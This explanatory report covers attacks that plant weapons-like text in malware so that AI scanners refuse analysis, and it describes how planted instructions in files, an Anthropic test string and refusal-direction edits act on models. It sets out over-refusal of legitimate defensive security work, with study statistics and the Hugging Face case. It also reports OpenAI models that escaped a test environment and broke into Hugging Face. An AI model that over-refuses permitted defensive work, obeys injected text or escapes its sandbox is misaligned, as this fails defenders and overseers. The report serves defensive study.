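# Attacks that make safety-trained defensive AI refuse its work

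## How a refusal can serve an attacker

Companies that build large language models train them to decline dangerous requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or writing malicious software. Security teams now use the same models to inspect suspicious files, read logs and investigate break-ins. An attacker can exploit this training by placing text that looks like a dangerous request above the malicious code in a file. The model may then refuse to inspect the rest of the file and miss the code.

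An *induced refusal* is a refusal that an attacker deliberately causes to stop a defender's work. The *trigger* is the content the attacker plants to cause it. By June 2026, at least one malware developer was trying this method by putting text about nuclear and biological weapons in a comment in spyware code, which never runs (Schneier, *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, 2026).

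### What defending models do

A *defending model* is an AI model that a defender uses to analyse files, logs or events, or to respond to an intrusion. Much of this work is sorting. Ryan Fetterman of Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, describes the usual arrangement in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (2026). A program extracts the readable text from a suspicious file and sends it to a language model, which helps to decide how urgent the file is, what kind of malware it might be, or what a particular function in it does. Fetterman calls this a new layer above the older tools that examine the program itself. Models are good at this work because they can often explain in plain English what obfuscated code does, even though its author scrambled it to hide its purpose.

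After a break-in, defenders go through logs to work out how the intruder got in and what the intruder reached. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected and analyzed an intrusion largely with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Defenders also harden systems by closing unneeded services, tightening permissions and replacing weak passwords, so that the next intruder can do less.

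Defenders have to discuss attacks to do their work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied requests that student teams made to language models during a US competition in which the students defend live systems against professional attackers. The requests included malware analysis, incident response and firewall settings. One example they give is the question "how does this persistence mechanism work?" A persistence mechanism is whatever keeps malware running after the computer restarts. Both someone removing the mechanism and someone writing its next version need the answer.

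Defensive and offensive work overlap in content as well as vocabulary. To explain what a piece of malware does, a model has to process working malicious code and describe how it operates, and a good description is useful to both sides. Security people call such knowledge dual-use. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that broad bans on topics therefore restrict legitimate defenders too much. Asking users what they intend provides only weak evidence, because attackers who want a model's help often claim to be security researchers.

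### What counts as a refusal

A *refusal* occurs when a model or its safety layer declines to answer. Campbell and colleagues call a direct statement such as "I can't help with that" a hard refusal. In a soft refusal, the model explains why it will not help or sends the user to a professional. In degraded assistance, it gives general advice but leaves out anything the user could act on. A refusal can also occur partway through a normal response, when a safety system cuts it off. Degraded assistance can be the hardest of these for an automated scanner to handle, because it contains no statement of refusal for a program to look for.

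An *over-refusal* is the refusal of a legitimate request. Every induced refusal is an over-refusal, but most over-refusals happen without an attacker, such as when a student asks how to remove a backdoor and gets a lecture on ethics instead of an answer.

Refusals have two main sources. The model may have learned to decline during training, or a *safety classifier*, a separate model that checks what goes into or comes out of the main one, may have blocked the exchange. Safety classifiers are often called guardrails. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, labels a conversation safe or unsafe but does not answer the user. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) uses the word safeguard for both learned behaviour and external classifiers, because either can mistake legitimate content for prohibited content. This error is called a *false positive*. Letting prohibited content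 through is a false negative, and deliberately causing one is a jailbreak. Research on the security of safeguards has dealt mostly with jailbreaks.

### A scanner that returns no verdict

Suppose a team checks every package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, before letting its developers install it. The checking program prompts a language model to act as a malware analyst and say whether the file pasted after the instructions is dangerous.

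The attacker has placed a block of text in a comment at the top of that file. Computers skip comments when they run a program, so the text doesn't change what the malware does. The text is unrelated to the package and resembles material on a subject that models must not help with, such as weapons. The malicious code is below the comment.

The model, or the safety classifier around it, responds to the prohibited-looking text and refuses the task. The checking program then receives a refusal instead of a verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous."

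The example is a simplified version of a real file. David Cohen, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, found similar text at the start of a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that copies itself from one victim to the next) that spreads through npm packages. Cohen (2026) reports in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that the malicious code was ordinary for that worm, and that a model could have recognised it as suspicious without decoding it. The text the attacker added prevented this by stopping the analysis.

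Attackers more often try to obtain a false verdict. They write in the file that it is a harmless test and that the analyst should report no problems. This is *prompt injection*, in which a model treats text in the material it is processing as an instruction. It works because the model receives the analyst's instructions and the suspect file as one run of text and cannot reliably tell where one ends and the other begins. Cohen compares it to SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types a command into a form and the database executes it instead of treating it as data.

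Fetterman traces the trick back to FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its opening comment describes the script to AI tools as a prime number generator, though it contains no code for prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts by at least four actors. Talos has tracked four malware families that carry text aimed at AI analysis, with 84 distinct samples from January 2025 to July 2026. The best techniques changed the result in the attacker's favor in about 35% of test runs, which is unreliable, but adding the text takes almost no effort. That rate covers embedded instructions in general, so the success rate of induced refusals may be different.

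To get a clean verdict, an attacker has to make the model believe a false claim over the evidence in the code, which the model can also see, so a better model should be harder to fool. Inducing a refusal doesn't require the model to believe anything false about the file. If a safety classifier cuts off the response, the defender receives the same thing whether or not the model could identify the malware.

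Whether an induced refusal is itself a prompt injection depends somewhat on the case. *GuardBreaker*, an analysis by the Slovak security company ESET of another piece of malware with such a comment, treats it as a very simple attempt at one, since the attacker's input reaches the model through the file it is analyzing. That description fits well when the planted text is phrased as a request and the model declines as though its user had made it, but less well when a safety classifier reacts to the subject alone. A classifier can block a passage about weapons without mistaking it for an instruction, so teaching the main model to ignore instructions inside files may not be enough to prevent these refusals.

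### Wrong answers and missing answers

Security researchers distinguished these two harms long before language models. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes two goals for a classifier that separates malicious from harmless input. The first is integrity, which means keeping attackers away from the things the system protects, and the second is availability, which means keeping attackers from interfering with normal operation. An *integrity attack* usually works through false negatives, as when a virus author wants the filter to pass a virus, while an *availability attack* usually works through false positives. The paper's example of the latter is a merchant who wants a filter to block a competitor's customers as intruders.

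*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes integrity violations from availability breakdowns. An integrity violation causes a model to produce incorrect output, as when an attacker persuades a scanner to call malware clean. An availability breakdown disrupts timely and reliable access to the model, which an attacker can do by making the scanner refuse.

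The scanner in the npm example, however, has to make two separate decisions, and the attacker uses an error in the first to prevent the second. The safeguard wrongly classifies the content as prohibited, a false positive, so the defending model never reports whether the file is malicious. The result depends on the program that called the model. If that program *fails open*, meaning that it lets an item through when a check gives no answer, the malware enters just as if the scanner had called it clean. An availability attack on the model has then become an integrity violation of the whole system. If the program *fails closed*, it holds the item back, which keeps the malware out but causes a delay and takes up an analyst's time.

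A *denial-of-service* attack makes a system unavailable to the people entitled to use it, for example by flooding a website with traffic until it can no longer respond to visitors. Zhang and colleagues apply the term to safeguards. In their usage, an attacker who can reliably trigger false positives on someone's requests denies that person the service, even though the server is running normally and answering everyone else. Campbell and colleagues use the term "safety-induced denial-of-service" even when there is no attacker and the defender's refusal comes from the safeguard alone.

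A person can usually notice a refusal and recover by rephrasing the question or doing the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues worry more about autonomous agents, which carry out a series of steps without supervision. An agent that has to analyse malware and then harden the affected machine may meet a refusal at either step, and it may leave the machine exposed while reporting the task complete. They infer this risk from a study of single exchanges between people and models, and did not test agents.

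### Two precedents

Turning a defence against its owner is an older idea. In the early 2000s, worms spread faster than people could react, so researchers built systems that generated signatures automatically. A signature is a pattern, often a short sequence of bytes, that identifies an attack. These systems monitored network traffic and extracted patterns from whatever looked suspicious. The network's outer defences then blocked everything that matched.

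Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how to make an automatic signature generator block legitimate traffic. They tested a generator called Autograph and tried to make it block ordinary requests for three university web pages. They first made two of their own machines look suspicious by having them behave as if they were scanning a network for victims. Those machines then sent pieces of the legitimate requests, which Autograph classified as parts of a worm and wrote signatures against. When the pieces were long enough for Autograph to process, at least 80% of attack rounds produced a signature that would block the chosen request. The tests were run offline on recorded traffic, without the background noise of a live network.

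Chung and Mok traced the weakness to what they called semantic-free signature generation. The system extracted patterns without checking what part they played in an attack, so it could build a signature from harmless bytes as easily as from harmful ones if they came from a suspicious source. A safeguard has a similar weakness if it reacts to a passage about weapons regardless of whether the passage is just an idle comment in a file under inspection. Chung and Mok also saw little merit in having a person approve each signature. The system would lose the speed that people wanted it for, and, by their account, administrators simply switch off a generator that needs manual checks every time.

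The second precedent concerns email. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that learns from messages already labelled as spam or as legitimate. It gives each word w a raw score between 0 and 1:

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. Suppose there are 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears in 50 legitimate messages and no spam, so its score is 0. An attacker then sends 100 junk messages containing the word, and the filter trains on them, correctly labelled as spam. The word's score rises to about 0.66. The filter later smooths these scores and combines them across a message, but an ordinary word now counts as evidence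 of spam.

The researchers did this with tens of thousands of words at once. When their messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The messages were so long that they contained far more than 1% of the words. A narrower attack targeted a single expected email, such as a rival's bid for a contract. With 300 attack messages against a mailbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target email changed its classification in 60% of cases.

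Both older attacks had to get material into the defence's training data and wait for it to change what the defence had learned. The attacker in the npm example can skip that stage because the model's developer has already taught it, for good reasons, what to refuse. Like induced refusal, the spam attack can also lead the victim to abandon the defence. Nelson and colleagues point out that a victim who keeps losing wanted mail may disable the filter altogether, which lets the spammer deliver any advertisement.

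## Which part of the system refuses

When a scanner gets no verdict on a file, the model itself or a safety classifier may have refused the request. Some services also pass a blocked request to another model, so the scanner gets an answer from a model it didn't call. The scanner receives a different response in each case, and a fix for one may not work for the others.

### Refusals the model has learned

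A developer first trains a language model to predict text and then, in *post-training*, teaches it to follow instructions and to decline some of them. A *trained refusal* comes from this second stage. The model writes it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, like any other answer, and no separate component decides to refuse. Researchers therefore look for the decision in the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token.

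In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed that refusal depends on a single direction in these activations. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, calculated that direction by running 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions through a model. They recorded the activations h at the last token of each instruction, just before the model responds, and subtracted one average from the other at each layer:

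r = (mean of h over harmful instructions) − (mean of h over harmless instructions)

The further a prompt's activations lie along r, the more likely it is that the prompt is harmful. The researchers can also cancel the direction's influence while the model is running:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂ + c r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, r̂ · h is the prompt's score along that direction, and c is the average score of harmless instructions. If harmless instructions average 1 and a prompt scores 8, the edit lowers its score to 1 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged.

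Yu and colleagues used this to study four kinds of jailbreak that had got harmful requests past three models. All four moved the activations towards the harmless end of the direction. When the researchers reset the score to its average for the original, undisguised requests, most of the attacks stopped working. This is good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals rather than merely accompanying them. Planted text that induces a refusal would presumably do the reverse, raising the score of a prompt whose real task is harmless, but the experiments did not test this.

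The same edit could reduce false refusals. If a legitimate prompt scores too high, lowering its score should let the model answer. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues have proposed a method of this kind that removes a single vector. But cancelling the whole refusal direction also makes the model answer requests it should refuse, which is roughly what a jailbreak does. A usable edit has to prevent mistaken refusals without affecting justified ones. The defender also needs access to the model's internals, which usually means running an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download.

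More recent work suggests that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate processes. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each pair being the same model before and after post-training. Every layer of these models has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which then processes the result at each position.

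To measure recognition, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using only a module's output. To measure refusal, they translated the activations into next-word predictions and checked how far each module shifted the balance from words typical of compliance to words typical of refusal.

Attention carried a clearer signal of harm than the MLPs did, especially in the early layers. This signal was present before post-training, which did not consistently improve it. In all 18 pairs, post-training strengthened the MLPs' push towards refusal words in response to harmful prompts. The push also shifted to later layers, with the final quarter supplying a median of 23% of it before post-training and 64% afterwards.

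Six of the models could reason at length before answering. The signal of harm remained readable throughout their reasoning, but the push towards refusal stayed weak until just before the answer began. A defending model of this type could therefore analyse a malicious file in its reasoning and still start its answer with a refusal.

Weng and colleagues also looked at harmless questions that sound dangerous. The questions that models refused had higher recognition and refusal scores than those they answered. But their recognition scores were still lower than those of truly harmful prompts, so a prompt can cause a refusal without looking as harmful as a real request for a weapon.

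Their remedy, Sentinel, reads both scores before the model writes its first word and decides whether to add a reminder to the prompt. The reminder can stress safety, helpfulness or both, and the activations are left alone. Across eight models, Sentinel cut refusals from 88.7% to 55.7% on legitimate requests that the models had tended to refuse. On jailbreak prompts that had mostly worked before, it cut the success rate from 96% to 35%. A fixed reminder to be helpful reduced false refusals almost as much, to 60%, but 68% of the jailbreaks still worked. The test prompts were benchmark questions, not malware with text planted in it.

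### Refusals from a safety classifier

In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes classifiers that monitor inputs and outputs for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It acknowledges that these filters sometimes block legitimate requests.

Planted text can trigger a refusal because the classifier evaluates everything the scanner sends, including the file, no matter who wrote it. Cohen points out that the passage would still cause a refusal if it were at the end of the file, since the safety layer assesses the whole input at once. Putting it at the top helps the attacker mainly against an agent that reads the file in stages, because the agent stops before it reaches the code.

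When an application *streams* a response, displaying each piece as the model produces it, a classifier can intervene at any point. When Cohen tested the Shai-Hulud sample, he saw partial analyses that had already noted the suspicious code and even the planted text. The guardrail then replaced them with a refusal. Some models he tried finished the analysis, and Gemini's result depended on whether he used the chatbot or the programming interface.

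Every response from Anthropic's programming interface (API) carries a *stop reason*, a short label for why the output ended. When a classifier intervenes, the label is "refusal". According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response can then contain either no content or a partial answer, which the developer should discard.

The response also has a field for the policy area that triggered the classifier. The named categories are cyber harm, biological harm, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general one for other harms. The field can also be empty. A JavaScript package would not normally contain text about biology, so a refusal in the biological category suggests that someone planted the text. A refusal in the cyber category is much weaker evidence of planted text, because Anthropic warns that harmless security work can also cause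 one.

Anthropic's pricing also suggests that mistaken blocks are more common in the cyber category. If a classifier blocks a request before any output, Anthropic charges for it in only three of the categories, including biology, where it had measured few false positives as of September 2026. It does not charge for such blocks in the cyber category.

A program can easily overlook these refusals because they arrive as successful responses, with HTTP status code 200, the standard code for a web request that worked. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss them. When a developer submits requests as a batch, a refusal is marked "succeeded". In Anthropic's service for running agents, the session goes idle after a refusal, and the stop reason can be the same as for a normal end of turn. Software between the model's API and the developer's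 program may also change the label. Inspect, the testing tool of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports a refusal as "content_filter".

Trained refusals are harder still to detect automatically. *Handle streaming refusals* lists them as standard text responses, so a program has to identify them from their wording. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent, however, because its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* includes the model's own refusals under the "refusal" stop reason. A developer who checks only the stop reason could therefore miss some trained refusals.

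### Requests that go to another model

A developer can have Anthropic's service retry a blocked request on another Claude model, called a *fallback*. In the simplest setup, the classifier reports a category and the service sends the same request to the model Anthropic recommends for that category. If Anthropic recommends none, the refusal stands. The developer can also list up to three fallback models, which the service tries in order.

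Retrying can work because Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to what that model can do. A less capable model may be allowed to answer a request that a classifier blocks on a stronger one. The attack then partly succeeds, because the malware still gets analyzed, but possibly by a weaker model.

If the block comes partway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text already written. Without streaming, it starts again without access to the first model's partial answer. In both cases the response includes the name of the model that finished the answer, and a marker shows the handover.

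The effect can outlast the request that caused it. For about an hour, the service keeps a record of which model took over a conversation and sends its later requests straight to that model. Anthropic calls this sticky routing and uses it to avoid paying for attempts that would probably fail again. Responses to these later requests still name the model that answered, but they carry no handover marker because no model declined the requests. During a long investigation, one planted passage could therefore leave a weaker model handling unrelated questions.

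Only a classifier's decision triggers the fallback. If the model itself writes a refusal, the service returns that text to the caller without trying the fallback model. The caller also gets the original refusal if the fallback model has reached its request limit. Anthropic advises developers to reserve enough capacity for the refusals they expect, but a sudden wave of flagged files could exceed that capacity.

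Automatic fallback to another model after a refusal is fairly new. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* documentation advised developers who met frequent refusals on two of the company's models to switch manually to a smaller one with different restrictions. Automatic fallback at first only worked from Claude Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

The launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 also showed that a safeguard can weaken an answer without refusing. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) pointed out that the system card, the document Anthropic publishes about a new model, described measures that limited Fable's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. Users would not be told. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company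 of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and, according to the announcement Willison quotes, promised that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cyber and biology requests already did.

The hidden limits did not apply to security work. If they had, a scanner would have received a poor analysis with no sign that it was poor, and its operators would have had no reason to try another tool.

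### Anthropic's test string

An early version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a string of characters that contained nothing dangerous but triggered a refusal whenever they sent it as a prompt. Developers could use it to test how their application handled refusals, instead of writing a prompt that broke the rules and hoping that the classifier reacted.

The string also worked when an application pasted somebody else's text containing it, such as a web page, support ticket or log, into the model's prompt. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that an attacker who could get the string into such text could stop Claude from responding. He attributes the risk to applications that put untrusted text into a prompt without precautions, and does not consider it a vulnerability in Claude itself.

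Lizzie Moratti, a security researcher who posts as morattisec, reported that Claude stopped even when she asked what the string was and linked to Anthropic's page about it. But the blogger Aphyr, who added the string to every page of his site to keep Claude away, found that Claude seemed to ignore it in ordinary paragraphs. In his tests, the string worked only inside the tags that mark text as computer code.

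Claude could also keep refusing after the first refusal. An application normally resends the whole conversation with each new message, because the model keeps no memory between requests. Once the string was in the history, the application sent it with every message, and it stopped every reply. Anthropic's instructions were to remove or change the turn that caused the refusal before continuing.

Such a stop could disable an automated reviewer completely. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes systems in which a model reads a submitted document and chooses which checks to run. If the document contains the string, the model stops before choosing, so no checks run and the system collects no evidence. The record can look like a normal completion unless the developer has written the controlling program to treat the stop as an error.

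The best-documented use of the string was against an AI agent on Wikipedia. In March 2026, editors discovered that the account TomWikiAssist belonged to a Claude-based agent that had been creating articles against the site's rules. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, one editor posted the string and the agent fell silent. When another editor tried it some days later, it had no effect, and an editor found evidence that the agent's operator had changed its code in the meantime. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* also reports the use of a "killswitch".

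The agent's published account, *The Refusal String Attack*, describes the failure from the operator's side. Each time the agent's scheduled program fetched the Wikipedia page, its session ended without an error message. The logs showed usage policy violations, so the agent appeared to have done something wrong. Removing Wikipedia from its list of goals did not help, probably because the string was still in the stored history. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then cleared the history and changed the code to replace the string before it could reach the model.

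The evidence that malware authors used the string is much weaker. Moratti had predicted that someone might put it in malware to prevent analysis. Frichette lists the technique as "seen in the wild", but supports this only with a one-line reference to some malware, without describing the sample or saying whether the string stopped anyone's analysis.

Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, according to Frichette, and later versions of the documentation leave it out. Disabling it weakened no protection, because the string was only for testing. Anthropic cannot simply stop the classifiers from reacting to text about weapons, which they are supposed to block.

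## How often defenders are refused when nobody is attacking the model

Defenders also get refusals on material that nobody has tampered with. When these are rare, a single refusal is a good reason to inspect the file by hand. But a security team that sees refusals every day has little reason to investigate one more, so a refusal induced by an attacker can pass for another false positive.

### Requests from a student competition

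In the main study of real requests, Campbell and colleagues analysed 2,390 prompt-and-answer pairs from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the US. They treated every request as legitimate. The answers came from three 2024 models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B.

A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained at least one typical phrase, such as a statement of inability, an apology, a reference to policy or a warning about misuse. The researchers also used keywords to sort the prompts into eight kinds of task. Keywords also identified prompts that contained any of eleven attack terms (among them "exploit", "payload" and "shell") and prompts in which the student claimed to be authorised. A typical claim was to be on the "blue team", the defending side in a security exercise.

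The program counted 291 refusals, or 12.2% of the answers. Claude refused most often, at 19.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 10.2% and Llama at 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of prompts with an attack term and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72.

Refusal rates also varied by task: 43.8% for system hardening, 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis. Campbell and colleagues attribute the pattern to overlap with the language of attack, which fits malware analysis but fits hardening less well. Hardening had the highest rate, even though someone closing unneeded services has less reason to discuss exploits than someone taking malware apart.

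The models refused 21.8% of prompts that claimed authorisation, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. The researchers suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned that people attempting jailbreaks often make the same claim. The models refused 50% of prompts that contained both an attack term and a claim of authorisation.

### How far the inferences hold

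The first weak point is the counting method. Three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and compared their majority verdict with the program's. The program flagged 50% of the answers as refusals, the researchers flagged 35%, and the verdicts matched on 80%. These figures imply that the program wrongly flagged 35 answers and missed 5 refusals, so about a third of the answers it flagged were not refusals.

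Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that their published rates are upper bounds doesn't quite follow. The paper describes the 200 answers as a random sample, but 50% of them were flagged, compared with about 12% of all the answers, so flagged answers must have been heavily overrepresented. If the sample's error rates hold for the full set, about 190 of the 291 flagged answers were real refusals, and the program missed about 105 others among the 2,099 it passed. The total refusal rate would still be close to 12%.

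The comparisons between groups are less reliable than the overall refusal rate, because the program's mistakes are probably spread unevenly across the groups. The phrases it treats as signs of refusal include "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". If a model examines a script and reports that it is potentially malicious, it has done what the defender wanted, but the program counts the answer as a refusal. This error should be most common in malware analysis and in answers about exploits, where the study found some of its highest refusal rates.

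The prompts with attack terms also weren't the same requests as the prompts without them. The paper calls the two sets semantically equivalent, but its main comparison doesn't match them in pairs, and a student who writes "exploit" may be asking for something riskier than one who doesn't. In one case, Llama refused to write a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, which the user wanted for training a team. The purpose was legitimate, but the tool is the kind attackers use, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the refusal was a mistake.

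The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained an attack term, and that about ten of those also claimed authorisation. The 50% refusal rate for prompts with both is therefore based on roughly five refusals.

The researchers came closer to running an experiment on claims of authorisation. They had a language model rewrite refused prompts to remove the claim while keeping the technical request, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But language models often respond differently to the same prompt on different runs, so resending the refused prompts unchanged might also have produced some answers. The paper reports no such control. In its published example, the rewriting also changed the stated purpose from training a team to improving "our skills". There is good evidence that claiming authorisation did not help these students, but weaker evidence that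 it made refusals more likely.

### Why attack terms predict so little

Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and evaluated them by *AUC* (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

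| Information the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Embeddings and keyword labels | 0.842 |
| Embeddings alone | 0.827 |
| Keyword labels alone | 0.669 |
| Which model answered | 0.623 |
| Attack terms and claims of authorisation | 0.572 |
| Kind of task | 0.569 |

The score of 0.572 looks odd next to the finding that attack terms nearly triple the refusal rate. Both can be true because so few prompts contain the terms. For a single yes-or-no feature, the formula is

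AUC = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

where a is the share of refused prompts that have the feature and b is the share of answered prompts that have it. By the study's percentages, about 36 of the 291 refused prompts contained an attack term, which is 12%, and so did about 82 of the 2,099 answered ones, which is 4%. The AUC for attack terms alone is then about 0.54. Nearly nine in ten refusals came in response to prompts that contained none of the eleven terms, so a team that removed those words from its prompts would have avoided few of them.

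The kind of task predicts refusals as poorly as attack terms do, even though requests for hardening and malware analysis were refused at high rates. Those requests were therefore probably a small part of what the students asked about. Which model answered was a better predictor than either the task or the attack terms.

The *embeddings* did much better. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Refused prompts also tended to have similar embeddings. Of the ten prompts nearest to a refused prompt, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% of the ten nearest to an answered prompt. Campbell and colleagues infer that the models refuse requests because their meaning is close to that of harmful content, not because they contain particular words.

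That is plausible, but an embedding also reflects a prompt's topic, length and phrasing, any of which could help the prediction. Students facing the same attacks may also have asked nearly the same questions, which would make refusals easier to predict from similar prompts. The researchers leave open what separates the refused region from the rest.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A newer case comes from a real break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. An intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's servers, then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. A language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped detect the break-in.

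During the investigation, the team wanted AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events left by the intruder, an automated system. The agents were to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The team therefore had to send a model large quantities of genuine attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channel through which the attacker controlled its programs. It first tried commercial models through their providers' APIs, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests.

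The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face. Hugging Face says the agents did in hours what would usually take days. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026.

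Hugging Face's first disclosure, on July 16, did not say which models had refused. They were still unnamed four days later, when *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model to battle* (Forlini, 2026) reported the company's criticism of American guardrails. Hugging Face named them on July 27 in a technical timeline of the incident. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* quotes the timeline as saying that Claude Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work". *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) also takes the names from the timeline. PromptArmor specifies Opus 5 and Fable 5, but the sentence it quotes has no version numbers.

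The two accounts from Hugging Face differ slightly. The July 16 disclosure says that using commercial models "did not work" and refers to "providers" in the plural. The later sentence names models from one company, describes them as the ones the team tried first, and suggests that they did some of the work. The incident can't be compared with the 12.2% from the competition because "a large part" is not a rate.

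Hugging Face reported that the refusals affected its analysis of the log, after its AI had already detected the break-in. Others have made the consequences sound worse. Cisco Talos' opinion piece *The safety penalty* states that the change of model delayed the response, but Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention a delay. Soni and Singh's Reuters article, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, describes the Chinese model as helping to "rein in" the intruder.

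Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that during an incident defenders can't have their tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" or their accounts flagged. He has a commercial interest in this view because Hugging Face's business depends on open models. But the company's disclosure is more moderate than the debate that followed. It says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advises defenders to have their own model ready before an incident.

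The intruder turned out to be a set of OpenAI models. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that it had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure the models' full ability, it had reduced their refusals and left out the classifiers it uses in its public products, so they ran without the kind of safeguard that stopped the defenders. The models broke out of the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and broke in to get them.

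There is no evidence that the models were trying to make anyone's AI refuse. OpenAI's later technical report describes their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. The refusals at Hugging Face were therefore ordinary over-refusals, in which guardrails reacted to the attack commands themselves. An intruder can cause such refusals unintentionally by leaving a large log of real attacks for the defender to analyse.

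### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Security teams had complained about Fable 5 before it appeared in the Hugging Face timeline. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, a review by the software security company Pixee, Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers hand requests to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions.

That figure covers everyone who uses the model, most of whom are presumably not doing security work, and it includes requests about biology, chemistry and copying the model as well as cybersecurity. It is therefore not a false-positive rate for defenders. If 2% of all sessions were defensive security work and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, along with another 1% of sessions on other subjects, the total would be 3%, well within Anthropic's figure. The figure also doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones.

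Pixee reports a test in which the classifiers worked as intended. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, gave Fable 5 offensive tasks against targets it had not seen before, and the service routed all 181 steps to Opus 4.8. O'Reilly concluded that the routing depends on content, not chance. If that also holds for defensive work, repeating a blocked request unchanged would not help.

Forlini recounts that in June the US government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, after reports of a jailbreak in Fable's cyber guardrails. That pressure gave Anthropic a reason to tolerate blocking some harmless requests, and may have led it to make its classifiers stricter.

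The complaints are mostly anecdotes. The security firm Luta Security objected to "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders and waste computing power, but this is a policy argument, not a measurement. *Open models, open harnesses, open security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes one case. The writer's team asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each through its company's programming tool, for a security review of the team's own open-source project. One stopped early and the other tried to hand the work to a less capable model. The problem was therefore not confined to Anthropic, and it arose even though the team had written the code itself.

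Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 Mythos grade hype*, by contrast, reports no blocks on a different kind of work. The company, which sells software security tools, gave the newly released Fable 5 a set of 200 security-related coding tasks, and the model took on all of them. Its answers passed the functional tests 59.8% of the time, so the problem there was code quality.

The results may differ partly because a forensic log is full of attacks, while coding tasks can be relevant to security without containing any. Timing may also matter, because Endor Labs ran its test at the model's release and Anthropic can change its classifiers at any time. Either way, a team that sees no refusals when it tests a model on coding tasks has learned little about how the same model will handle a live intrusion.

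### Log analysis with 66 configurations

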